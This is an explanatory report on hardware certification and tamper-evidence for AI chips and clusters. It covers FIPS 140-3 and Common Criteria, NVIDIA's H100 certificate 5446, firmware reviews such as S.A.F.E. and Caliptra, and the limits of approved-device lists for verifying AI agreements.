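# Hardware certification and tamper-evidence for AI chips and compute clusters

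## What has to be verified about an AI chip or cluster?

Hardware certification and tamper-evidence let outsiders check claims about equipment they do not own. In certification, an independent body examines a product against a written standard and publishes the result. Tamper-evident equipment keeps traces of interference that a later inspection can find. Banks have long used both for card terminals, and nuclear inspectors put seals and cameras on stores of fissile material. The same ideas now appear in proposals for governing artificial intelligence, because AI depends on accelerators, special chips that do the arithmetic of training and running models. The data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit) is the common example. Developers join thousands of accelerators by fast networks into a cluster and use it as one machine.

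Chips attract this attention because they are physical objects, and so easier to track than data and algorithms, the other ingredients of AI, which anyone can copy and send abroad. They are also rare. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts high-end data-centre AI chips at less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules for them need not affect phones or cars.

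### From chip to cluster

A design company, most often NVIDIA, draws up an accelerator's circuit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the manufacturing chain that follows as very narrow. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic, and only ASML makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips. Only three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. TSMC also dominates the packaging step that joins processor and memory into one module.

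More companies then become involved as the module is built into a cluster. The module goes onto a circuit board, boards go into a server with ordinary processors and network cards, servers go into a rack, and cables and switches connect racks into a cluster. NVIDIA's *Segment Information* lists add-in-board makers, distributors and original design manufacturers (contract firms that build servers for other companies) among the company's direct customers. These buyers are often not the users. NVIDIA estimates that 76% of its fiscal 2026 data-centre revenue from Taiwan-headquartered customers was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe. Once the cluster is installed, a data-centre operator runs the building, technicians replace failed parts, and a cloud company may rent the cluster to a customer who never sees it.

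In 2024, NVIDIA launched a system that connects 72 of its Blackwell GPUs with 36 general-purpose processors. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs would need about 140 of these systems. A verifier can count new chips at a few factories, but then has to track them through many companies and buildings.

### Four claims, and what one leaves open about the others

A statement about AI hardware usually bundles together four claims:

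- **Identity:** this is the chip that it is supposed to be.
- **Integrity:** nobody has altered the chip, its firmware or the equipment around it.
- **Location:** it is in the stated place.
- **Use:** its owner uses it as declared.

Suppose an operator declares 10,000 accelerators and states that they only run finished models for customers (inference) and never train new ones. A verifier sends each chip a challenge, and 10,000 genuine chips answer with valid cryptographic replies. This confirms the chips' identity but not their integrity, since someone may have soldered a device onto the board without affecting the chip's secret key. The verifier then opens a sample of servers and finds no tampering. The inspection still doesn't show how the chips are used, because an unaltered accelerator can train a model as well as run one. Location also needs its own check, because an unaltered chip works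 equally well in the wrong country.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, divides the verification of use into two checks, one that the declared work took place and another that nothing else ran on the same machines. If the operator in the example serves customers with 60% of its capacity and trains a model on the rest, every record it shows of its inference work can be true without revealing the training.

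A verifier also has to check for undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden clusters as a separate task, and argue that a verification regime is only about as strong as its weakest part, because a rational cheat picks the route with the lowest chance of detection. Even a perfect check on the 10,000 declared chips would not reveal another 10,000 in a warehouse. Some technical proposals explicitly exclude undeclared clusters. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a way to expose undeclared work only on a known cluster.

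Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how many chips could be unaccounted for, using figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Epoch located facilities that hold about 3 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 15%, though it looked only for large and visible sites. It traced many more, 15.7 million, to the companies that own them, but knowing the owner doesn't establish where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, still enough for a hundred clusters of the size in the example.

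Overhead imagery helps find large sites. Ten thousand NVIDIA H100 data-centre GPUs draw about 10 megawatts and need a cooling plant that looks unusual on a building of that size. One satellite-image classifier found every facility in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four below. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary-looking air conditioning. These thresholds rest on a single open-source analysis, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may do better. The thresholds also apply only where nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that, with deliberate concealment, even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out.

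Checks on declared chips are still useful. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that a covert violator's secret data centres would probably be small, while monitoring under most plausible regimes would cover all of the largest data centres. If an agreement tracks every new chip from the factory onwards, the only hidden chips will be ones that already existed when the agreement began.

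### Prover and verifier

The prover is the party that makes a claim about its hardware, and the verifier is the party that checks the claim. Baker and colleagues take both terms from computer security. The prover may be a company or a government, and the verifier may be a regulator, a customer, a rival state or an international body. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes that two states can hold both roles at once, each demonstrating its own compliance while checking the other's. The prover usually has secrets to protect, above all the weights of its models (the numbers that training produces, which in effect are the model), so it wants evidence that convinces the verifier without revealing those secrets.

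How strong the evidence must be depends on whom the verifier distrusts and what a mistake would cost.

An export official mostly cares about identity and location. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, published in late 2024 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reported that US officials had no reliable way to know who held AI chips after export. It recounts a case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, bought 2,400 chips through a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. The inspectors' evidence may have been accurate on the day, so an export official needs a check that can be repeated. The official can tolerate some misses, because a good chance of detection makes smuggling riskier and gives investigators a lead.

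A cloud customer cares about integrity, which here means that the rented chip runs approved firmware and that the machine's operator cannot read the data on it. The customer normally trusts the chip's manufacturer and has a contract to rely on if something goes wrong.

Treaty partners have the hardest job because a rival government may control the building, the staff and perhaps part of the chip supply, and no court can enforce the agreement. A signed report from a chip can satisfy a cloud customer but gives little assurance to a treaty partner who suspects the chip's manufacturer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty under which parties accept continuous on-site verification of total chip usage at declared clusters. According to its commentary, reasonable assurance will probably take some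 combination of cameras, on-chip mechanisms and in-person inspectors. If the available methods can't provide enough assurance, the owner must power off the hardware, and inspectors or other approved mechanisms keep checking that it stays off.

### Hashes, signatures and the root of trust

Most remote checks on a chip combine a few basic tools.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed calculation produces from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a slight change to the file gives a completely different one. For a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A prover can therefore commit to a file by handing over its hash today, keep the file secret, and produce it later if the verifier challenges it. Cankaya and colleagues apply this to all the data that enters and leaves a data centre, with a separate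 secure facility to examine the challenged data so that the verifier never reads it. The verifier needs to challenge only a random sample of the records. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, then *k* random challenges catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 challenges have a 96% chance of catching the prover, however many records there are.

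A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key keeps it secret and uses it to sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this message, but not that the message is true or that the right party still has sole control of the key.

Firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls a chip or server. An attacker who replaces it can change both what the chip does and what it reports. The usual defence is secure boot, in which the chip checks the firmware's signature at startup and runs only firmware that the approving party, normally the manufacturer, has signed. This depends on the root of trust, the small part of the chip that holds its secret key. According to a RAND study summarised in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the manufacturer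 fuses keys into the H100 GPU during production. The chip can then sign an attestation, a report of its identity and firmware, which the verifier compares with the manufacturer's published fingerprint of the approved version.

No lower layer checks the root of trust. If someone extracts the secret key, another device can pose as that chip. If the manufacturer signs malicious firmware, whether willingly or after a theft of its signing key, secure boot accepts it. Deliberate flaws in the circuit are worse. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of methods for checking chip design and fabrication, which found that no single technique gives sufficient assurance against a highly capable adversary, and nobody can patch such sabotage once the chip is in service. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier who distrusts the manufacturer might take over the power to approve firmware. That would protect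 against malicious firmware signed with the manufacturer's key, but not against a sabotaged circuit.

### Tamper-evident, tamper-responsive, tamper-proof

Equipment is tamper-evident if interference leaves a trace that an inspection can find. Baker and colleagues test for this by asking whether somebody could disable or undermine a feature discreetly. An attack may still succeed, and somebody has to inspect the equipment to find the trace, so Baker and colleagues call for random inspections of hardware that is only tamper-evident. The trace alone doesn't identify who interfered or why, since an authorised repair can leave the same one.

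Tamper-responsive equipment acts when it detects interference. Ansari describes a proposal for an auxiliary chip, called a guarantee processor, that monitors an accelerator from inside a protective enclosure. If sensors detect an intrusion, the system wipes its secrets and can permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. No inspector has to be present. The weak point is that an intrusion the sensors miss triggers no response.

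A tamper-proof device would be one that nobody could successfully tamper with. No real device meets that standard against every attacker, but the literature uses the word loosely, often for cameras and enclosures that are actually tamper-evident or tamper-responsive. It is useful to ask what happens when someone with time and money opens a "tamper-proof" box.

### Which attacker, and how strict a standard?

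Ansari answers by sorting adversaries into tiers.

Commercial actors want to avoid licence costs or reporting duties. They mostly attack the system's logic, either by modifying firmware where secure boot is weak or by restructuring their workloads so that a monitor misclassifies them. Signed firmware and hardware roots of trust can in principle counter these attacks, and high-end accelerators already have some form of both. However, the RAND study found that these chips' existing features do not protect the GPU itself from physical attack.

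Well-resourced non-state groups can attack individual devices with commercially available tools. They can infer a secret key from a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, or make a licence check malfunction by disturbing the chip's voltage as the check runs.

States with specialised laboratories can open a chip, probe its wiring and edit its circuits with a focused ion beam. Ansari thinks even a state could not do this economically to thousands of chips. He worries more about the supply chain, where a backdoor inserted during design, fabrication or packaging would affect a whole production run.

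From this he concludes that governance hardware does not have to be tamper-proof. For commercial and non-state actors, cheating only has to cost more than complying. For states, an attack has to leave evidence that can be found later through an inspection, a cross-section of the chip or a mismatch in a registry. His model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose safeguards aim to provide assurance that a state's violation would be detected.

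For rules on large-scale AI this seems right to me​asure by, and the sampling formula above helps to show why.

[Correction: the sentence above is garbled. It should read: "For rules on large-scale AI this standard is a good fit, and the sampling formula above helps to show why."]

Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of high-end chips working for months, so a violator has to tamper with many chips and keep them altered. If an operator alters 1,000 of its 10,000 accelerators, an inspector who examines 50 at random has a 99.5% chance of picking at least one altered chip. That is also the chance of detecting the tampering only if the inspector recognises the trace on sight, which is a big assumption.

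Sampling works badly when altering one chip is enough. If the operator alters a single accelerator, those 50 inspections have a 0.5% chance of including it, and even 5,000 inspections have only a 50% chance. One breach can be enough when the target is information. Ansari lists this among the limits of the nuclear analogy: whoever gains access to model weights can copy and distribute them without the physical obstacles that slow the movement of fissile material. Frontier models can reach terabytes, which may make the copying somewhat easier to notice, but discovering a broken seal a month later wouldn't recover the weights. Similarly, the theft of one manufacturer's signing key could undermine every chip that accepts it.

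There is a good case for protecting secrets of this kind to a stricter standard, with equipment that destroys its keys before an intruder can read them. O'Gara and colleagues want anti-tamper techniques that withstand well-resourced attackers, potentially including states. When CNAS looked at commercial products in 2024, manufacturers did not typically design them to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

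Neither standard offers much protection against a backdoor added at the factory. Adding one doesn't require opening an enclosure, so it breaks no seals and triggers no sensors. Comparing a suspect chip with another from the same production run won't reveal the backdoor either, because the two will match.

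## What does a laboratory certificate for a chip establish?

Few buyers of an accelerator can check its circuits or firmware themselves, and manufacturers won't show their designs to every customer who asks. The usual solution is laboratory evaluation, in which the manufacturer shows its design in confidence to one independent laboratory. A public authority then publishes the outcome as a validation certificate, which states that the laboratory tested a named version of the product against a named standard.

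The main standard for accelerators so far is FIPS 140-3 (Federal Information Processing Standard 140-3), which the United States and Canada use for equipment that encrypts, signs or stores keys. It was not designed to verify AI agreements. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security jointly run the validation programme. US federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive data have to buy validated products, so vendors mostly seek validation to win government customers.

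### From boundary to certificate

The vendor first draws a boundary around the "cryptographic module", meaning the hardware, software and firmware that perform the cryptographic operations. The laboratory tests what is inside that boundary. Thales TCT, which makes hardware for storing keys, points out that the module may or may not be the product on sale. It gives the example of a server in which the validated module is one internal card.

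On a processor, the module can be even smaller. atsec's *Cryptographic Testing*, a testing laboratory's list of certificates, includes one from October 2025 for AMD's "Turin" server processors. The module is a cryptographic coprocessor, a small security unit inside the chip, and its boundary excludes the cores that run customers' programs. Someone who reads only that "AMD's Turin has a FIPS certificate" could easily think the certificate covers the whole processor.

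The vendor also chooses a target security level and writes a security policy, a public document that describes the boundary, the functions inside it, who may use them and the settings under which the validation holds. Some certificates hold only if the operator has applied tamper-evident seals where the policy specifies.

An accredited laboratory, which the vendor selects and pays, then tests the module. It gives the module test inputs for each cryptographic algorithm and compares the outputs with the correct answers. It also reads the source code and design documents, checks that the module stops working when a self-test fails, and examines the physical protection. During testing, the vendor can appear on a public list of products under test, which NIST's *IUT List* (2026) ("implementation under test") describes as a marketing service. Being listed means that the vendor has a contract with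 a laboratory and that the laboratory has the module and its documents. NIST has no detailed information about the module at this stage.

When the laboratory submits its report, the module moves to a second list, for products under government review. According to NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026), the laboratory first pays a fee, and NIST assigns the report to reviewers when they are available. The reviewers, laboratory and vendor then exchange questions. The *FIPS 140 MIP entry* (2026) from sec-certs, an academic project that archives certification records, covers a cryptographic module from NVIDIA's Vera, a general-purpose processor. The module spent 4 days at the fee stage and 22 days waiting for a reviewer, and had then been under review for at least 51 days.

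If the reviewers are satisfied, NIST posts an entry for a specific version of the product. *NIST CMVP VALIDATION RECORD*, the Vietnamese vendor Mobile-ID's copy of its own entry, lists certificate 5331 for a security token with the part number "Trusted-Key" and firmware V1.3.02. It also gives the level (3), the laboratory, the validation date (16 June 2026), the expiry date (27 January 2031) and the version of the security policy. The certificate would not cover a token with firmware V1.3.03, even if the update only repaired a flaw.

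The two governments also sign a consolidated certificate for each month's validations. Its version column isn't a substitute for the online entry because it is sometimes empty. The November 2025 certificate gives exact hardware and firmware versions for a security module made by Privoro but none for the products listed just before and after it (NIST, 2025). It also includes a notice that the certification mark does not imply endorsement of the product by NIST or either government.

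### The four levels

FIPS 140-3 has four security levels. When the person holding the equipment might be the attacker, the most important difference between the levels is their physical requirements.

| Level | Physical protection | Control over who operates the module |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts, with no special protection against opening | None required |
| 2 | An opaque coating or casing on which tampering leaves visible evidence; seals or pick-resistant locks on any covers | The operator proves a role, such as administrator |
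| 3 | A hard coating or strong casing that an intruder would probably damage the module by removing; opening a cover erases the keys; protection against, or testing under, abnormal voltage and temperature | The operator proves an individual identity |
| 4 | Detection of penetration from any direction, with immediate erasure of keys; active protection against abnormal voltage and temperature, and against deliberately induced faults | The operator proves an individual identity with more than one factor |

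In the previous section's terms, Level 2 is tamper-evident, and tamper-response begins at Level 3. The table fits cards and boxes better than single chips. A chip has no cover to open, so at the higher levels the standard relies heavily on a coating whose removal would probably wreck the chip. At Level 2, many chips qualify with their ordinary black plastic package, because grinding or dissolving it leaves marks.

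Few products reach Level 4, the highest level. In atsec's list, most of the recent entries are Level 1 software. The Level 4 entries include two IBM security modules, the 4769 and the 4770, which are plug-in cards that hold keys for banks and other large institutions. They show that a company can build and sell hardware to this standard. But these cards do little computing and give off little heat, and wrapping a sensor mesh around an accelerator that draws 700 watts is much harder.

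The laboratory rates the module in up to eleven areas, including physical security, and the overall level is the lowest of the ratings that apply. For example, several Apple modules in atsec's list have "SL2/PHY3" in their names, meaning overall Level 2 with physical security at Level 3. The overall level is therefore only a minimum for the physical rating, which readers have to look up separately.

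A FIPS 140-3 certificate at any level is also weak evidence that a chip resists "non-invasive" attacks, such as inferring a key from the chip's power use, unless the vendor chose to claim a defence and have the laboratory check it. The standard has an area for these attacks, but NIST introduced it without approving any test metrics for that area, and vendors have generally been able to mark the area as not applicable.

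### The H100 and certificate 5446

Among AI accelerators, NVIDIA's H100 has publicly gone furthest in this process. Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* announces that the chip completed validation at Level 2, under certificate 5446. Corsec, the consultancy that helped NVIDIA through the process, has an interest in presenting the result well, but the certificate number is easy to check against NIST's register and there is little reason to doubt it.

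The announcement has no date, but NIST issues certificates in numerical order, and nearby certificates show that 5446 almost certainly dates from 28 or 29 July 2026. atsec lists certificate 5445 under 28 July. ExecutiveBiz reported that certificate 5450 belongs to a Thales key-storage module, and Intelligence Community News' *Thales TCT’s post quantum HSM achieves FIPS 140 3 Level 3* puts the announcement of that validation on 29 July.

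sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2025), a copy of NIST's testing list from August 2025, gives the H100 an entry date of 22 February 2024, 29 months before its certificate. The chip stayed on the testing list for at least the first 18 of those months. The February 2024 listing showed only that a laboratory had been contracted to test the H100, not that the chip was secure.

NVIDIA had announced the H100 in March 2022 and launched systems with its successor, Blackwell, in 2024. The certificate came after customers had installed very large numbers of H100s, and it does not cover Blackwell. It covers an H100 only if the chip's part number and firmware match the NIST entry and its operator uses the settings in the security policy. As of late November 2026, NIST's public testing and review lists showed no NVIDIA products, though NIST withheld one entry from the testing list and eight from the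 review list.

Corsec's announcement gives the overall level and the certificate number, and refers readers to NIST's site for the security policy. It omits the boundary, the tested hardware and firmware versions, and the separate physical rating, all of which a verifier needs. The physical rating must be at least 2, because the overall level can't exceed it. NIST's testing list called the module "H100 Tensor Core GPU", which suggests that the boundary encloses the whole processor, but a product name isn't enough to confirm that.

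What the certificate establishes depends heavily on where NVIDIA drew the boundary. If the boundary enclosed only the security unit on the silicon, the laboratory tested the place where the secret key sits but not the high-bandwidth memory, which holds model weights during use. A boundary around the whole package would include that memory, and the package surface would have to show tampering. A boundary around the circuit board would add the power supply and the wiring between chip and connector, which is where someone would solder on an extra device. The certificate could have the same name and level in all three cases.

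A Level 2 validation is useful to a customer because an outside laboratory has confirmed that the encryption works as specified and that the module checks its firmware before running it and handles keys according to the rules. The rest of hardware verification depends on these functions. NVIDIA says it added an on-chip root of trust and a startup process that measures the firmware for later attestation in Hopper, the H100's design generation. Attestations from the chip would be worth little if the underlying cryptography were faulty.

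On the same page, NVIDIA mentions countermeasures against fault injection, such as the voltage attack in section 1, which it added in earlier generations. They may work well, but Level 2 does not require a laboratory to test them, because the requirements on abnormal voltage start at Level 3. The certificate therefore gives much more assurance against a firm that tampers with firmware, the least capable attacker in section 1, than against a well-equipped criminal group. Against a state laboratory with a focused ion beam, it gives almost no assurance beyond the likelihood that an attack would leave visible damage.

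Set against the four claims from section 1, the validation looks like this.

A laboratory certificate helps establish a chip's identity only indirectly. The laboratory tests a few samples of a design, not the 10,000 chips in the operator's racks, so someone has to confirm by other means that those chips are H100s with the validated firmware.

For integrity, Level 2 requires that physical interference inside the boundary leave a mark, but an inspector can't easily see an H100 in service because it sits under a heat sink or cold plate. The laboratory compares the documents with the source code but does not compare the finished silicon with the design, transistor by transistor, so a backdoor added at the factory could pass certification undetected.

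**Location** and **use** are outside the standard, which has no requirement about where a module stands or what work it does.

The rest of the server needs its own certificates, and there might be many. On NIST's lists, Hewlett Packard Enterprise has separate entries for iLO 7, its controller for managing servers remotely, and the secure enclave inside it, while makers of solid-state drives enter theirs by model. Even if an operator built a machine entirely from validated parts, no laboratory would have examined how the parts work together.

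### Common Criteria

Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is an international standard for evaluating the security of almost any IT product. Unlike FIPS 140-3, which has a fixed list of requirements, it lets the vendor write the claims in a "security target". This document describes the product, the threats it should withstand, the security functions that counter them and the conditions it assumes. A licensed laboratory evaluates the product against the security target, and a national authority issues the certificate. Governments or industries can also write a template, called a protection profile, so that competing products have to meet the same claims.

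The evaluation assurance level (EAL), from 1 to 7, sets how thoroughly the laboratory examines the chip. At EAL1, it checks that the functions work as described. At EAL4, it also studies the detailed design, inspects at least part of the source code or circuit description, and attempts attacks. At EAL7, the vendor must supply formal mathematical proofs about the design. A higher level means more scrutiny of the same claims, so a narrow security target at EAL6 can be less useful to a verifier than a broad one at EAL4.

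NVIDIA holds a certificate of this kind for software that lets several systems share one computer in a vehicle, but not for an accelerator. sec-certs' *NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1* records an EAL4+ certificate that the Dutch scheme issued in February 2026, valid for five years, after evaluation by the laboratory SGS Brightsight. The plus sign means that the vendor added a requirement from a higher level or from outside the levels, in this case ALC_FLR.1, which concerns procedures for dealing with reported flaws. On a smart card, the plus often stands for testing against highly capable attackers, so two EAL4+ products can differ greatly in how hard evaluators tried to break them.

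Common Criteria is better than FIPS 140-3 at specifying which attackers a product can resist. Evaluators score each attack they consider by the time, expertise and equipment it needs, and by how much knowledge of the product and access to it the attacker must have. The total determines whether the product resists attackers of basic, moderate or high potential. Laboratories that evaluate smart cards at the top of this scale use much of the specialised equipment that section 1 attributed to states. A verifier could fairly easily map Ansari's tiers of adversary onto such a scale.

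A certificate applies only under the assumptions in the product's security target, which may state that the product will be kept in a physically secure room and run by trustworthy administrators. This is reasonable for a company protecting its own servers from hackers. In an AI agreement, however, the operator, who owns the room and employs the administrators, is the party under suspicion. An accelerator could therefore earn a high assurance level without any evaluator considering the attack that most worries a treaty partner. The security target is public for this reason, and its assumptions are worth reading before the level.

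Recognition between countries is also limited. States in the Common Criteria recognition arrangement generally accept one another's certificates only up to EAL2, or when the evaluation used a jointly agreed profile. Beyond that, a government that didn't oversee the evaluation has no duty to accept the certificate.

### Reviews of firmware: S.A.F.E. and Caliptra

Both schemes are slow compared with firmware updates, which vendors may release several times a year. In October 2023 the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, launched a lighter scheme called S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement). A vendor hires a security consultancy that the project has approved and gives it the firmware's source code. The consultants look for vulnerabilities, the vendor fixes what it can, and the consultancy signs a short public report that gives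 the scope of the review, the problems that remain and the hash of the firmware version it examined.

A customer can compare the hash of the reviewed firmware with the firmware hash in a chip's attestation to learn whether the machine is running the code that the consultants read. A FIPS certificate gives a version number, which serves the same purpose less directly because somebody has to match the number to the actual code. If a vendor changes a small part of its firmware, the consultancy can review just the change.

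S.A.F.E.'s design also creates weaknesses. No public authority checks the consultants' work, the vendor pays them, and the short report omits most of the detail an outsider would need to judge how thorough they were. The review also covers firmware but not physical attacks. Large cloud companies, which buy enough hardware to insist on a review, can accept these limits because they already trust the consultancies and control their own buildings.

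Consultants can also review a design before anyone builds it into a chip. Caliptra is an open-source design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into their own processors. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started it so that data-centre chips from different companies would prove their identity and firmware in the same way. In 2023 the security firm NCC Group reviewed a pre-release version.

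That is almost one vulnerability per person-day, in a component that exists only for security and that engineers from four large companies had designed with care. The review plainly worked, because it removed 26 flaws before chip makers put the design into silicon, where some of them would have been impossible to fix. But a short search that finds flaws at this rate gives no reason to think it found them all.

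The version NCC Group reviewed is now out of date. Caliptra reached version 1.0 in 2024, and that October Microsoft announced version 2.0, which added circuits that did not exist at the time of the review. They run post-quantum cryptography, the algorithms meant to withstand future quantum computers. S.A.F.E. began with three approved consultancies, including NCC Group, and has since admitted more. Together the two projects have made it normal for rival chip companies to share a security design and publish the results of outside reviews, which was unusual for this kind of hardware a few years earlier.

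Caliptra's open design has an advantage over any certificate, because a verifier who distrusts NIST, NCC Group and NVIDIA can still read the design and hire its own experts. But the verifier can't read the design of the rest of the chip or see how a manufacturer has connected Caliptra to it. An accelerator with a flawless root of trust may still report false measurements if the surrounding circuits give the root of trust the wrong firmware to measure.

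### Does any scheme test governance claims?

No published scheme appears to certify a governance claim for an accelerator. Such a claim might be "this chip keeps a count of its computation that the owner cannot reduce" or "this chip will not join a cluster of more than 1,000 others without a licence". FIPS 140-3 could cover the keys and signatures behind such a function, but it has no test for whether the count is right.

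Certifying a device against its own owner is an old idea, however. NIST's list of products under review in November 2026 includes "postal security devices" from Pitney Bowes and Quadient. These devices sit inside postage meters in customers' offices, hold the credit the customer has bought and deduct the value of each stamp. The customer has physical access to the device all day and would profit from printing free postage, so the postal service is in the position of the verifier. It accepts the meter's accounts because of the protected module inside.

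The digital tachograph is even closer to what AI agreements would need. European law requires most heavy lorries to carry one to record how long the driver has been at the wheel, and its main parts must have Common Criteria certification. The protection profile treats drivers and hauliers as possible attackers. Some of them found that a magnet on the gearbox could stop the motion sensor from registering that the lorry was moving, so the certified recorder stored "at rest" while the lorry was being driven. Regulators responded by requiring a second, independent source of motion data.

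An accelerator that meters its own use could fail in the same way. The lab might confirm that nobody can alter the stored count, but the operator might instead attack whatever feeds the counter. A protection profile for accelerators would therefore have to place the sensors, key and log inside the boundary, name the operator as an attacker with unlimited physical access, and set the attack potential to match the agreement. O'Gara and colleagues want protection that holds up against states, which would put the attack potential at the top of the Common Criteria scale. Export controls can tolerate missing a few chips, so a level well below that might be enough for them.

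Common Criteria looks like the better starting point because it allows new kinds of claim, which FIPS 140-3 does not. Its main drawback is time. Certifying the H100 took 29 months under a scheme with settled requirements and experienced laboratories. A first evaluation against a new profile, using test methods that don't exist yet, would probably take longer, and the manufacturer might have replaced the chip before the certificate arrived. The delay would matter much less if the evaluation covered a small auxiliary component that stays the same over several generations of accelerator, which is a good argument for keeping the governance functions separate from the main processor.

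Treaty partners would also have to agree on the laboratory. China runs its own certification of commercial cryptography, but Chinese companies also submit products to the American and Canadian scheme to win customers. Alibaba Cloud and Hikvision both had cryptographic software in NIST's review queue in November 2026. An encryption library reveals little to a foreign laboratory, however. To test a governance function at a high assurance level, evaluators would need the firmware and circuit descriptions of a leading accelerator, and the manufacturer or its government may refuse to let a rival's experts see them.

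## How far can an approved-device list be relied on?

An approved-device list, such as NIST's register of validated modules, is a published record of the product versions that have passed a scheme's evaluation. Buyers rely heavily on these lists because checking an entry takes a minute, while commissioning a laboratory evaluation takes months. A treaty could also rely on one by allowing only listed accelerators in declared clusters.

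An entry, like the certificate behind it, covers a version of a product. It doesn't show that the unit in the rack is that version, or that nobody has altered the unit since it left the factory. Amazon's cloud servers, for example, contain Nitro cards, which handle networking, storage and security. NIST's *AWS Nitro Card Security Engine*, the entry for one component of those cards, gives the firmware version as "HAL-rel-3.2-uemu-fips" and describes the processor and operating system used in the test. It lists no serial numbers, and an outsider can't work out from it how many cards with that firmware Amazon has installed or which servers hold them.

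NVIDIA also publishes a list that pairs server models with particular GPUs and network cards. One entry pairs Supermicro's SYS-521GE-TNRT server with NVIDIA's L40S GPU. The list helps buyers choose a configuration that works, but it doesn't identify individual machines either.

Someone has to check that the equipment matches its entry on the list. Staff can read a version number from a label or a management screen, but altered firmware can display any number. If the chip supports attestation, it is better to compare its attestation with the manufacturer's reference measurement.

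### How entries come and go

A new entry must pass the government review described in section 2. According to NIST's *Modules In Process*, staff first quickly check the laboratory's documents and may send them back. After the review, the laboratory and the government do a final check together, and if they find a new problem, the module goes back a stage. Appearing on the in-process list is voluntary and does not guarantee approval, so a vendor's claim that its chip is "in process" is weak evidence that the chip will be approved.

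A new entry is Active for five years. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program CMVP* (2020) explains that federal agencies may buy the module for new and existing systems during that time. The entry then becomes Historical. An agency can keep a Historical module in an existing system if it accepts the risk, but should not buy one for a new system. NIST can also revoke an entry, after which nobody may cite it as proof of compliance.

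Certificates often expire for reasons unrelated to the product. NIST scheduled all remaining certificates under the older standard, FIPS 140-2, to become Historical on 21 September 2026. sec-certs' *AWS OpenSSL FIPS Provider* describes one of them, which covers an Amazon encryption library. NIST validated the library in April 2023 and updated its entry in October 2025, but the certificate was still set to expire eleven months after that update. Expiry does not make the library any weaker. A greater danger is that a module can stay Active after somebody finds a flaw in it.

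Entries also change while they are Active. A newer Nitro security engine received certificate 5310 on 4 June 2026, and sec-certs records an update on 29 June. A verifier who relies on an entry should keep a dated copy.

### How long a listing takes

Waiting times have varied a lot. atsec's *Recent and Upcoming Changes in the CMVP* (2020) put the government queue at around nine months. The backlog persisted, and NIST eventually offered "interim validations", whose certificates carry a caveat. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* gives 3 June 2024 as the date NIST would start processing them.

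sec-certs' copies of NIST's lists make it possible to reconstruct how long individual modules spent at each stage. The table draws on sec-certs' *AWS Nitro Card Security Engine SSMAE*, sec-certs' *Intel FNIC Control Plane Cryptographic Module* and sec-certs' *NVIDIA Vera PSC Cryptographic Module*. The Intel module belongs to a network controller. All the figures are approximate because some days have no copy.

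| Module | Fee stage and wait for review | Under review | Answering comments | Total in government process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro security engine | 329 days | 25 days | 23 days | 377 days, to June 2026 |
| Intel network controller | 250 days | 50 days | 41 days | 341 days, to May 2026 |
| NVIDIA Vera | 26 days | at least 51 days | not reached | at least 77 days, to 6 November 2026 |

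Excluding the laboratory stage, the Nitro module spent 87% of its time waiting for the review to start. It entered NIST's testing list on 17 September 2024, according to sec-certs, and received its certificate more than 20 months later. The Level 1 certificate covers one engine that encrypts data and computes hashes. Two other Nitro modules, for networking and for storage encryption, were still at laboratories in late November 2026, according to NIST (2026).

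Vera waited less than a month, which may be a sign of improvement. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) lists 281 modules in the government process in February. By 23 November NIST had 183, about a third fewer. Vera was not on the public list by then, but that doesn't mean it had passed.

More reviewers would not remove all the delay. About 50 of the 174 modules that NIST listed in November were waiting for a laboratory to answer comments, and one Cisco module had been at that stage since January.

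These times are long compared with the life of a chip design. NVIDIA said in 2024 that it would release new data-centre designs every year. At the Nitro module's pace, a design that entered testing on launch day would get its certificate after its successor had gone on sale. The H100 took 29 months to get its certificate. A treaty that required chips to be listed before installation would either delay every new generation or push its parties to grant exemptions, and the exempt chips would be the most powerful ones in service.

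### The update dilemma

Firmware changes faster than hardware. If a vendor releases new firmware every three months and the government stage takes a year, the certified version will be four releases behind by the time the certificate arrives.

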